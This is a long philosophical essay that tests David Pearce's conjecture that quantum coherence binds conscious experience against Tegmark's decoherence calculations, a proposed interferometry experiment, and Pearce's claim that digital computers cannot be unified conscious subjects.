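Pearce writes that if Tegmark's calculations, "as distinct from his conclusions", are roughly right, the brain's simulation of the world must run at between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ coherent "frames" per second. He takes each frame to be both a superposition of feature neurons and a complete, unified experience. Someone who watches a red ball for a second would have at least 10¹³ such experiences, one after another.

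These rates are one divided by Tegmark's longest and shortest decoherence times. The lower rate corresponds to his microtubule figure, so it doesn't apply to a theory about whole neurons. For neurons the rate would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ per second, and higher if many neurons took part. In his 2010 abstract, Pearce put the "refresh rate" at "many billions per second", which is too slow even for the microtubule figure.

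### Experience as a state

Tegmark says he tacitly assumes that consciousness is identical to certain brain processes. A process takes time, and one that involves firing neurons takes at least a fraction of a millisecond. Pearce treats an experience as a state, which a brain could be in for any length of time. Tegmark's calculation doesn't settle who is right, since no known law sets a minimum duration for an experience. Introspection can't reveal a minimum either, because noticing and describing a moment takes hundreds of milliseconds.

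Pearce's premises also imply that very short experiences exist. In Vinding and Pearce, he grants that "Nothing at all!" is the obvious answer to what such a brief superposition feels like. But if everything physical is experiential, that answer must be wrong. Tegmark's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, such as that experience depends on a state's later effects. Many philosophers would accept that premise, but it doesn't follow from his calculation.

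Pearce's reply therefore rebuts the claim that quantum coherence is too brief to be a basis for experience. He still has to explain how such a short state could contain an experience as rich as seeing a red ball roll, and to show that the brain ever enters that state.

### Film frames and felt time

Pearce compares the succession of frames to a film. The audience sees continuous movement at 24 frames per second, and he says the film would look the same if it ran 10¹⁵ times faster. But a film looks continuous because the viewer's visual system responds slowly and outlasts the individual frames. Pearce has no such viewer to appeal to, as he acknowledges when he warns that an inner spectator would need another spectator inside it. He also says he is explaining only the unity of experience at one time, not a self that persists through time, which he considers a fiction.

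Any sense of movement must therefore be present within a single frame. Pearce claims that each frame can encode "hundreds of milliseconds of phenomenal time", just as a few cubic millimetres of cortex can encode a vast space. He is partly right, because a representation of a duration doesn't have to last that long. A page of sheet music can represent several minutes of music, but it does so because of how people write and read it. Similarly, a motion neuron indicates movement because it responds to what reached the eye over the preceding tens of milliseconds, and because other neurons then respond to it. None of that happens within a frame, so Pearce needs the movement to be intrinsic to the quantum state. He has no method for working out from such a state what the experience is.

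Gaps between firings are another problem. If a colour neuron fires 50 times a second and each firing lasts a millisecond, it is firing only 5% of the time and would be at rest in most frames, although the ball looks steadily red. Pearce says that people don't notice "dropped and mangled frames" because other frames don't represent them, and that memories form over hundreds of milliseconds or longer. This could explain why nobody remembers the gaps. But it also makes the memory of a unified red ball poor evidence that any particular frame was unified, because the memory comes from slower processes that Pearce leaves to ordinary neuroscience.

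### Decay times and refresh rates

Tegmark calculated how quickly a superposition would decay if a neuron were already in one. We can't infer from this how often new superpositions form, just as we can't infer that a camera takes a thousand pictures a second because its flash lasts a thousandth of a second, since the flash has to recharge. To turn the decay time into a frame rate, Pearce needs a process that produces a new coherent superposition as soon as the last one has decayed, and he doesn't describe one.

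Tegmark thinks the superposition never properly forms. He says superpositions of different mental states decohere "already during their process of formation".

His collision formula gives a rough idea of how early this happens. Suppose, generously, that all N = 10⁶ sodium ions begin to separate into their two positions at once, at their thermal speed v of about 330 metres per second. While the separation vt is much smaller than the wavelength λ of the colliding particles, the coherence that remains after a time t is

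exp(−NΛv²t³ / 6λ²),

where Λ is the collision rate for one ion, about 10¹⁴ per second. The exponent reaches −1 after about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. By then the two positions are only about 0.0003 nanometres apart, and they would have to be more than 30,000 times further apart to lie on opposite sides of the membrane. (Tegmark's 10⁻²⁰ seconds is for ions that are already that far apart.) So the neuron is never in a coherent superposition of firing and resting. It is at most in a superposition of states so similar that they have practically the same voltage.

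Pearce's main defence is that superpositions of neurons must exist if quantum mechanics holds without collapse. Such superpositions do exist, but they include the neurons' surroundings, and Pearce denies that this larger superposition is a mind. His account needs coherence among the neurons themselves, which the absence of collapse doesn't guarantee.

### What can happen within a frame

In a frame of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, a sodium ion at body temperature moves about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, and a fast nerve impulse, at 100 metres per second, moves 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Light travels only 3 × 10⁻¹² metres, a few hundredths of the width of an atom. The gap at a chemical synapse is 20 to 40 nanometres wide, so light would take roughly ten thousand frames to cross it, and neurons cannot signal to each other within a single frame. This is also true at Pearce's slowest rate, with frames of 10⁻¹³ seconds, because an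 impulse moves less than the width of an atom in that time.

Pearce could reply that a frame doesn't need to contain signals, because its unity is a feature of the state at one time. Entangled particles do share a joint state without exchanging signals, but something has to entangle them first. A colour neuron in a superposition would decohere long before its influence could reach a shape neuron. Physicists can entangle distant particles because they protect the particles, and any light that passes between them, from disturbance. Neurons in warm, salty fluid have no comparable protection.

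### Red and round

Pearce doesn't specify the quantum state he has in mind, and an example with two neurons shows why that matters. One neuron responds to red and the other to roundness. F means firing and R means resting, with the red neuron listed first. Three joint states could be relevant.

| Joint state | Result of checking both neurons | Entangled? |
|---|---|---|
| FF | Both are firing | No |
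| (FR + RF)/√2 | Exactly one is firing | Yes |
| (RR + FF)/√2 | Both are firing or neither is, with equal probability | Yes |

When someone sees a red ball, neuroscientists expect both neurons to fire. This is FF, a product state, which lacks the unity Pearce wants. The second state is the most natural reading of "a superposition of the red neuron and the round neuron", but in it the two neurons never fire together, which is the opposite of the synchronous firing Pearce hopes to reinterpret.

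In the third state the neurons always match, but half the time neither fires. Giving FF more weight makes the brain signal "red and round" more reliably, but it also weakens the entanglement, which limits how much of this kind of unity the brain can have. If the probability that both neurons fire is 99%, the entanglement between firing and resting is at most about 0.08 bits, out of a possible 1 bit.

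Pearce could avoid the trade-off by saying that both neurons fire in every part of the superposition, and that the parts differ only in microscopic details such as the exact positions of ions. This seems to be his best option because small differences decohere more slowly. But those details carry no information about red or round, so he would have to explain why entangling them joins the two features.

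Pearce explains his idea by quoting the physicist Paul Dirac, who says that a superposition of two states has properties "in some vague way intermediate" between theirs. The quotation makes the difficulty clearer, because a red ball is fully red and fully round.

The philosopher David Bourget raises a similar objection to Stapp's quantum theory of mind in *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind*. He argues that the theory fails to explain the unity of consciousness for essentially the same reason that local interactions may seem unable to explain it. Pearce's theory differs from Stapp's but is open to the same objection.

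### Dreamless sleep

Pearce says that binding is absent in dreamless sleep, when the brain is effectively "just packs of neurons". If binding is coherence, coherence should differ greatly between waking and dreamless sleep. Tegmark's formulas give no reason to expect this. In them, the decoherence time depends on temperature, ion concentration, and how many ions move and how far. If the brain cooled by one degree during sleep, the decoherence time from ion collisions would change by about half a percent.

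Neurons also keep firing in deep sleep. Large groups of cortical neurons fire together, often more synchronously than when the person is awake. If apparent synchrony is really superposition, as Pearce suggests, a lot of binding should occur in deep sleep.

Pearce could say that the sleeping brain has coherent but disorganised states, or that people have unified experiences in deep sleep and forget them. Both replies are consistent with his premises, but neither fits his claim that a dreamlessly sleeping brain isn't a mind. If waking differs from sleep in the pattern of neural firing rather than the amount of coherence, proponents of a classical theory of consciousness can appeal to the same difference.

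### Seeing one definite outcome

Pearce thinks his conjecture would also help to solve the measurement problem in quantum mechanics. If superpositions spread from small things to large ones, why does nobody see a cat that is both alive and dead? *Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, a review of a collection of that name, presents the problem as a conflict between three claims:

1. An observer's mental state depends entirely on the wave function.
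2. The wave function always obeys a linear equation such as Schrödinger's.
3. A measurement leaves the observer in a single mental state with a definite record.

In the usual no-collapse account, a measurement does not have a single outcome. If someone measures an atom whose spin is in a superposition of up and down, the atom and observer end up in a state of the form (up, sees up) + (down, sees down). Decoherence prevents the two parts from interfering, so each contains an observer who sees one definite result and knows nothing of the other. Tegmark adds that reducing decoherence in the measured object would make no difference, since the brain would decohere anyway. He concludes that we are "never even close" to perceiving a superposition of different perceptions.

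Pearce (2018), in *A Non-Circular Solution to the Measurement Problem*, claims the opposite: "Only superpositions are ever experienced." He objects that adding other branches, in which other observers see other outcomes, doesn't explain why anything seems definite to anyone. He instead explains this by distinguishing the content of an observation from its vehicle, the brain state that carries it. When someone sees a live cat, the content is a definite cat, but the vehicle is a superposition of the neurons that represent its features. In a 2016 note on the BLTC Research site, he writes that there are "no definite outcomes", only superpositions that represent them.

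The distinction is reasonable, since a brain state doesn't have to resemble what it represents. But Pearce seems to combine two different superpositions. The measurement problem concerns a superposition of seeing a live cat and seeing a dead one. His proposed vehicle is a superposition of colour, shape and movement neurons within the experience of seeing a live cat. Even if that explained why the cat looks like one object, it wouldn't explain why the live and dead alternatives don't blend. He still needs decoherence to explain that, as in the usual account.

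Pearce's objection to the usual account also depends on his view of binding. He complains that people who talk of observers assume that observers are unified. This is fair, because decoherence doesn't explain why a brain in one branch has a unified experience. But someone who thinks classical neurons can form a unified mind has no further problem here, so definite outcomes provide no independent support for frames.

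### Selection among superpositions

Even if brief coherent states exist and are experiences, most would presumably be noise. Pearce needs to explain why they form an experience of a lion when a lion is approaching, rather than of a flying purple dragon, to use his example. His answer is "quantum Darwinism", the physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory that a system's surroundings disrupt most of its possible quantum states but leave some nearly unchanged. The surviving states leave many copies of the same information in the surroundings. For example, light scattering off a ball carries many records of where the ball is, which is why different people can agree about its position.

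Pearce argues that a selection process operates in the brain, where superpositions that resist decoherence slightly better survive. He says that even the tiniest heritable resistance would be enough for natural selection to act on. An early animal that experienced unified patches of light and dark could tell day from night and would outcompete relatives with only separate "pixels" of experience. Pearce says the selection within the brain is over a hundred orders of magnitude more powerful than ordinary natural selection, and he compares doubts about it to early disbelief that evolution could produce human beings.

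Zurek's mechanism seems to work against Pearce. The surroundings of a neuron quickly register whether its ions are inside or outside, so the "firing" and "resting" states survive and superpositions of the two disappear. Copying this information is itself a form of decoherence, so a very strong selection pressure of this kind would only remove Pearce's superpositions more thoroughly.

Selection in Zurek's sense also favors the wrong property, because a state survives by being stable, whether or not it matches something in the world. Two superpositions that involve the same number of ions moving the same distance would decohere equally fast, whether the neurons represented a lion or a dragon. Pearce suggests that training a neural network makes some of its states more resistant to decoherence, but he gives no mechanism, and learning mostly changes the connections between neurons, which don't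 appear in Tegmark's formula. In Vinding and Pearce, he says he would love to read a paper called "Quantum Darwinism in the CNS" but isn't capable of writing it.

### Effects on behaviour

Ordinary natural selection could favour unified experience only if such experience affected what animals did. A grazing animal escapes a lion by running, and it runs because neurons fire and muscles contract over many milliseconds. Pearce accepts the standard account of neural networks on those timescales. If that account explains which neurons fire, the animal will run whether or not its neurons were briefly coherent, and natural selection would not favour the coherence.

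Pearce replies that experience has causal power because it is the inner nature of everything physical. But on that view, the separate experiences of decohered neurons have causal power too. His account needs coherence itself to have an effect, and according to Tegmark's comparison of timescales, coherence ends far too soon to influence whether a neuron fires.

The brain might amplify tiny differences. Tegmark discusses Stapp's argument that the positions of a few calcium atoms could affect which pattern of activity the brain settles into. He allows for such effects but treats them as randomness, which wouldn't help an animal recognise a lion. Chalmers (2017), in *I’m David Chalmers, philosopher interested in consciousness, technology, and many other things*, thinks it is worth exploring whether small differences in experience could grow into large ones, but doubts this alone would solve the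 combination problem, which he calls the hardest problem for panpsychism.

The same difficulty applies to what people say about their experience. Saying "I see one red ball" requires moving the lips and tongue, which again depends on neurons firing over milliseconds. Pearce himself asks epiphenomenalists, who believe that experience has no effects, how they could have grounds for talking about experience if it played no part in causing what they say. The same problem arises for his frames if coherence doesn't affect firing. People would then report unified experiences whether or not their neurons were ever coherent, so their reports would be no evidence that coherence is what unifies those experiences.

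## The interferometry test and the claim that digital computers cannot be conscious subjects

If people would report unified experiences whether or not their neurons were coherent, Pearce needs evidence that doesn't come from reports. He proposes to look for the coherence directly by testing for interference among neurons in a dish.

### The protocol

Pearce thinks experiments on living people or animals are impossible for the foreseeable future, so he would start with a network of cultured neurons. Experimenters would connect the network to an input and output device and train it to recognise several objects. They would use standard recording methods to find which feature neurons fire together for each object. They would then look for interference on sub-femtosecond timescales and identify the neurons involved.

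Pearce predicts that if the network recognises a chair, the interference will involve all the neurons that fire together for the chair, and no others. Interference involving the neurons for a hippopotamus would count against his account.

| Result | Pearce's conclusion |
|---|---|
| No interference, or a departure from the Schrödinger equation | Superposition breaks down in neurons, as collapse theories predict, and his conjecture is false |
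| Interference unrelated to the object | The superpositions are noise, Chalmers is right about the structural mismatch, and the conjecture is false |
| Interference involving exactly the neurons for the object | What looks like binding by synchrony is really binding by superposition |

Only the structural match would favour Pearce over his critics. Quantum mechanics without collapse already predicts fleeting superpositions throughout the network, although the superposed states differ far too little for one to count as firing and the other as resting. Interference alone would therefore be evidence against some collapse theories without supporting Pearce's account of binding.

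Pearce says the experiment would be decisive and leave no room for excuses, which seems too optimistic if the result is negative. An instrument that was too slow or too insensitive would detect no interference even if the conjecture were true, so Pearce's supporters could always ask for a better instrument.

### What a match would show

Pearce says that on any classical account of mind a match would be physically impossible or vanishingly improbable. I think that depends on what the instrument detects. Ions rush through the membranes of firing neurons but not resting ones, so any measurement sensitive to moving ions would pick out the firing neurons. The detected neurons would then match the object even if nothing had bound them together.

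The experimenters would need to show that the neurons share one entangled state. They would also need a control, such as two unconnected dishes of neurons, one responding to red and the other to roundness at the same moment. If the same signal appeared across both dishes, it would indicate simultaneous firing rather than binding. Pearce's protocol doesn't include such a control.

If the experiment passed these checks too, Pearce would deserve a lot of credit for a prediction that almost everyone expected to fail, but the result still wouldn't show that coherence is experience. A cultured network can't report experiences, and nobody knows whether it has any. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states consist in what they do, could accept coherence as the mechanism by which the brain combines features. A dualist could say that separate laws connect coherent states to experiences.

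Pearce compares his proposal to the discovery that light is an electromagnetic wave. Light doesn't appear in Maxwell's equations, but the speed they give for electromagnetic waves equals the speed of light, which made the identification inevitable. Physicists had measured the speed of light independently, whereas Pearce has no comparable number for an experience, and a list of neurons is a much weaker match. His case would be stronger if he could use the quantum state to predict something about the experience itself, such as which of two colours would look more like a third.

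### What interferometers can do now

In his protocol, Pearce gave fullerenes, molecules of 60 or 70 carbon atoms, as his example of what interferometers could then handle. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, demonstrated interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms. Each cluster was about 8 nanometres wide and had a mass of over 170,000 daltons, more than 200 times that of a 60-atom fullerene. (A dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom.) According to the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity*, these clusters have held the mass record for matter-wave interference since 2026.

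The clusters form in cold gas at 77 kelvin and fly through a vacuum at about 160 metres per second. They cross three standing waves of ultraviolet light, nearly a metre apart, each with bright stripes every 133 nanometres. The bright stripes of the first wave ionise clusters, which drop out of the experiment, so the dark stripes act as slits. Passing through a narrow slit makes a cluster's sideways momentum uncertain, so its quantum wave spreads out. The second standing wave shifts the phase of different parts of the quantum wave, which then interfere. The researchers slide the third standing wave sideways and count the clusters that get through.

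The count rose and fell with a visibility of up to 0.10, which is v in the formula ½(1 + v cos φ). Stripes alone don't prove interference, because classical particles passing through gratings can also produce them. Pedalino and colleagues therefore varied the power of the second laser beam, and the visibility followed the quantum prediction, not the classical one. Clusters of 400,000 to a million daltons gave even clearer stripes, but the two predictions were too similar at that mass to tell apart. Pearce would likewise need to calculate how his instrument would respond to ordinary synchronised neurons, and then find a result they couldn't produce.

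The gap between these clusters and a neuron is smaller than one might expect. A cluster contains about 7,000 sodium atoms, and its wave spreads over more than ten times the cluster's width. A firing neuron moves about a million sodium ions by 10 nanometres. Pedalino and colleagues also mention an experiment that put a vibrating solid with an effective mass of 16 micrograms into a superposition. That is tens of thousands of times the mass of a typical neuron's cell body, although the solid's two positions differed by only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres.

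The main difference between the clusters and a neuron is isolation. A rough calculation from the cluster's size and the pressure in the Vienna apparatus suggests that gas molecules hit a cluster about five times a second, so most clusters finish their 12-millisecond flight without a collision. The million sodium ions in Tegmark's neuron together undergo about 10²⁰ collisions a second. A neuron would stop working in a vacuum or at 77 kelvin, and Pearce acknowledges that experimenters can't cool a functioning network.

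Interference experiments also need repetition. Each cluster adds one count, and a pattern appears only if the phase is nearly the same for thousands of clusters. The Vienna apparatus kept its pattern steady to within 3 to 5 nanometres for several hours. A living network never returns to exactly the same microscopic state, so φ would vary from trial to trial. The average would then be ½, the same as without coherence.

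A matter-wave interferometer tests a superposition of an object's positions. Pearce needs to test a superposition of different states of several neurons, but he doesn't describe an instrument that could do so. The instrument would have to recombine those states before they decohered. Tegmark's figures imply that a superposition of firing and resting would decohere in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Pearce calls this part of the protocol "fiendishly hard" but feasible in principle.

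Physicists will probably observe interference with heavier objects. Pedalino and colleagues expect to reach the mass of small viruses and think another factor of a hundred in mass is conceivable. *Proposal for matter-wave interferometry with a rare-earth-doped microparticle* (2026) describes a way to observe interference with a microscopic particle that contains a single rare-earth ion. In the type of interferometer it discusses, the distance between the two paths is ħkT/m, where ħk is the momentum the beam splitter gives the particle, T is the time and m is the mass. The paths of a particle a thousand times heavier therefore separate only a thousandth as far in the same time. Such progress could support Pearce's assumption that quantum mechanics has no collapse, but it wouldn't provide a way to test neurons in a dish.

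In Vinding and Pearce, Pearce says that there are probably more elegant tests and that he isn't especially optimistic about a result soon. The consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson (2026), in *Pearce in Tepoztlán*, reports from a conversation in May 2026 that Pearce had made no progress on the experiment and was candid about it. (Gómez Emilsson edited these notes with the AI model Claude, so they are a paraphrase.)

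### The argument about digital computers

Pearce's views on computers follow from his views on neurons. A digital computer stores information as bits, each of which must be definitely 0 or 1 when the next part of the circuit reads it. Decoherence keeps the bits definite. On Pearce's account, decoherence also separates a unified experience into pieces, so the process that makes digital computing possible prevents the computer from being a conscious subject. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, slides for a conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley, Pearce (2026) writes, "Digital computers can function only because they are not phenomenally-bound subjects of experience."

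The argument doesn't depend on what the computer can do. Pearce applies it to language models and to a "whole-brain emulation", a program that reproduces the activity of a particular person's brain. The emulation might talk like that person and claim to see a red ball, but Pearce thinks it would be a micro-experiential zombie. In Vinding and Pearce, he imagines replacing every 0 and 1 with a tiny experience and running the program as before. He says neither more complex code nor faster execution would blend these experiences into one.

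Vinding supports this with examples of computers whose parts are plainly separate. One is made of billiard balls that bump into each other, and another of lighthouses that exchange signals over hundreds of kilometres. It is hard to believe that either could have a unified experience, or to say where that experience would be.

### Superpositions in chips

Pearce accepts that computers have quantum hardware. If quantum mechanics holds without collapse, the electrons in a chip must form fleeting superpositions, as neurons do. He therefore needs to explain why superpositions in neurons amount to a mind and those in chips do not.

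Pearce's remark that a program wouldn't run unless its bits were decohered doesn't explain this. A processor running at 4 gigahertz takes 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds for each step, long enough for 25 billion frames of 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A bit needs to be definite only when another component reads it. Coherence that ended within one frame would not disturb the program, just as his frames are too short to disturb the firing of neurons.

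Brains, like digital computers, need definite signals. A neuron must either fire or not fire to control a muscle reliably. If decoherence at the level of signals rules out a mind, it rules out minds in brains as well. If only extremely short timescales matter, Pearce can't exclude chips by pointing out that their bits are classical.

Pearce could answer that evolution has shaped the superpositions in brains to represent the world, while those in chips are noise. He calls binding that doesn't track anything useful "psychotic". But that is a difference in what the experiences represent, not in whether they are unified. On his premises, a chip might still have a rapid series of unified experiences, though they would be meaningless, unrelated to its program, and very different from those of a human mind.

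### If the conjecture is false

Evidence against coherence in the brain would not show that computers can be conscious. Pearce's premise that classical parts cannot form one subject is separate from his claim that coherence binds experience in the brain. Vinding points out that one can doubt digital sentience without accepting the quantum conjecture. For example, if an electromagnetic field binds experience, a chip might have the wrong kind of field.

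However, a failed experiment would weaken Pearce's own case against digital minds, which relies on physicalism, the view that physics describes the world completely. He says that failure would also refute his attempt to save physicalism. In the interview, he grants that digital computers might be conscious if abstract programs had the power to create experience, and he rules this out only by assuming physicalism. Someone who gave up physicalism after a failed test could become a dualist like Chalmers, who has argued that a silicon system with the same functional organisation as a brain would have the same experiences.

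### Functionalism and Aaronson's alternative

Functionalists reject the premise that classical parts cannot bind. They think a system has a unified experience if its parts work together in the right way, for instance by making information about colour, shape and movement jointly available for memory, speech and action. On this view, the mind doesn't need an additional physical unity.

In a 2016 talk, *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson presents an argument, common among his colleagues in computer science, that computers can be conscious. Suppose surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that did the same job. You would behave normally throughout and go on saying that you saw one red ball, so it seems arbitrary to pick any replacement as the one that ended your experience.

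Pearce could reply that the chips don't do the same job, because they lack the quantum properties that bind experience. But the chips would only need to fire at the same times as the neurons, and coherence ends too soon to affect that timing. He would then have to say that the patient gradually lost all unified experience without being able to notice or report it. This is possible, but it makes his view harder to accept.

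Functionalism has strange consequences too. Aaronson asks whether everyone on Earth could create a mind by each simulating a neuron and passing slips of paper around. He also asks whether an enormous table listing a person's response to every possible five-minute conversation would be conscious, and whether a computer that runs the same program three times to catch errors would have three minds. A functionalist needs to say which computations produce consciousness, and requiring "the right organisation" doesn't settle these cases.

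Aaronson tentatively suggests that consciousness requires more than computation. A conscious being might have to take microscopic details that nothing has recorded since the early universe and amplify them into large-scale events, such as decisions. This process would be irreversible, because it sends information away in radiation that nobody could catch up with. A lookup table or a group of people passing slips of paper wouldn't meet this requirement. Nobody could exactly copy a being that did, or predict what it would do, whereas anyone can copy an ordinary program.

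This is nearly the reverse of Pearce's position that coherence makes a mind and decoherence breaks it up. Aaronson suggests that a being that never decohered irreversibly would not be conscious. He says that if physicists could put a person into a coherent superposition and observe interference, there would be nothing it was like to be that person during the experiment. His suggestion allows for fleeting coherence inside a brain, but large-scale coherence would be evidence against consciousness.

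Both views give some reason to doubt that ordinary programs are conscious, but Aaronson is much less certain than Pearce. Aaronson presents his idea as speculation and says that, to be safe, he would not delete the last copy of an AI.

### The 2010 prediction

In 2010, Pearce predicted that digital computers and robots with classical architectures would never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require a solution to the binding problem. This prediction can be tested without an interferometer. He called even the most sophisticated silicon robots "lame in a real-world setting".

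Driving in a city seems to be such a task, since a driver has to work out which traffic light applies to which lane and which moving shape is a cyclist. By 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Visual models can outline the objects in a video and follow each one as it moves. Some have mixed up which colour belongs to which shape in crowded pictures, but people make similar mistakes when they see a picture only briefly. Robots provide some support for Pearce, since in 2025 they were still slow and unreliable at housework in unfamiliar homes. But they were improving with ordinary digital hardware, and their difficulties may come from poor dexterity or too little training data.

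The prediction looks wrong if "binding" means combining features well enough to act on them. Pearce told Vinding in 2021 that engineers can use "workarounds" for a computer's inability to bind. He could say that driving never required phenomenal binding, but he could then say the same of any task that a computer mastered, which would make the prediction hard to test.

This reply also weakens Pearce's argument that animals evolved unified experience because it helped them survive. If a classical system can track moving objects and avoid collisions without unified experience, natural selection could have produced animals that did the same.

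Pearce has since admitted that recent progress in AI surprised him. In his 2026 slides, he expects mindless "quasi-superintelligences" soon. He now says that computers can never enter the "empirical realm", by which he means experience itself. This is a much safer claim than the one he made in 2010. A system with no experiences can't explore them from the inside, but that doesn't help to show that computers have none.

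### Quantum computers

Pearce's argument doesn't apply to quantum computers, which work by keeping their bits coherent. In 2010 he said they might have kinds of unified consciousness unknown to living things. In his longer paper, he lists superfluid helium and superconducting devices among the systems that count as unified subjects on his criterion, and says future quantum computers might too.

It is unclear why Pearce refers only to future quantum computers. Superconducting quantum computers already entangle many quantum bits and keep them coherent for around a ten-thousandth of a second, some 10¹⁶ times longer than Tegmark's figure for a neuron. If coherence makes something a conscious subject, these machines seem to be better candidates than brains. Pearce can say their experiences would be simple or utterly unlike ours, but his criterion gives him no reason to exclude current machines.

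Pearce doubts that inorganic quantum computers could suffer. When Vinding asked, Pearce said he saw no more reason to expect pleasure and pain in such a computer than the taste of garlic. He suspects that pleasure and pain depend on properties of carbon and liquid water, but he calls this his best guess and doesn't say which properties. In his 2026 slides, he answers "Maybe. But probably not" to the question of whether such computers could have minds that feel pleasure and pain. He is more worried about artificial networks of living neurons, some of which he thinks could suffer.

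### How confident Pearce is

The slides call a digital mind "an oxymoron", but Pearce is less certain of the theory behind this claim. Gómez Emilsson reports that he gives non-materialist physicalism a probability of about 50%, and about the same to an explanation nobody has thought of yet. The quantum conjecture, as Pearce presents it, assumes non-materialist physicalism and several other things, so he should give it a probability below 50%. He could still be more confident that digital computers lack minds, since other theories also imply this.

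But at the end of the slides, Pearce asks his audience to believe his claims about binding and "digital zombies" only if interferometry confirms a perfect structural match. He says that most people talk nonsense about consciousness and that he probably does too. He then asks what "playing safe" would mean for the treatment of machines, and leaves the question open.
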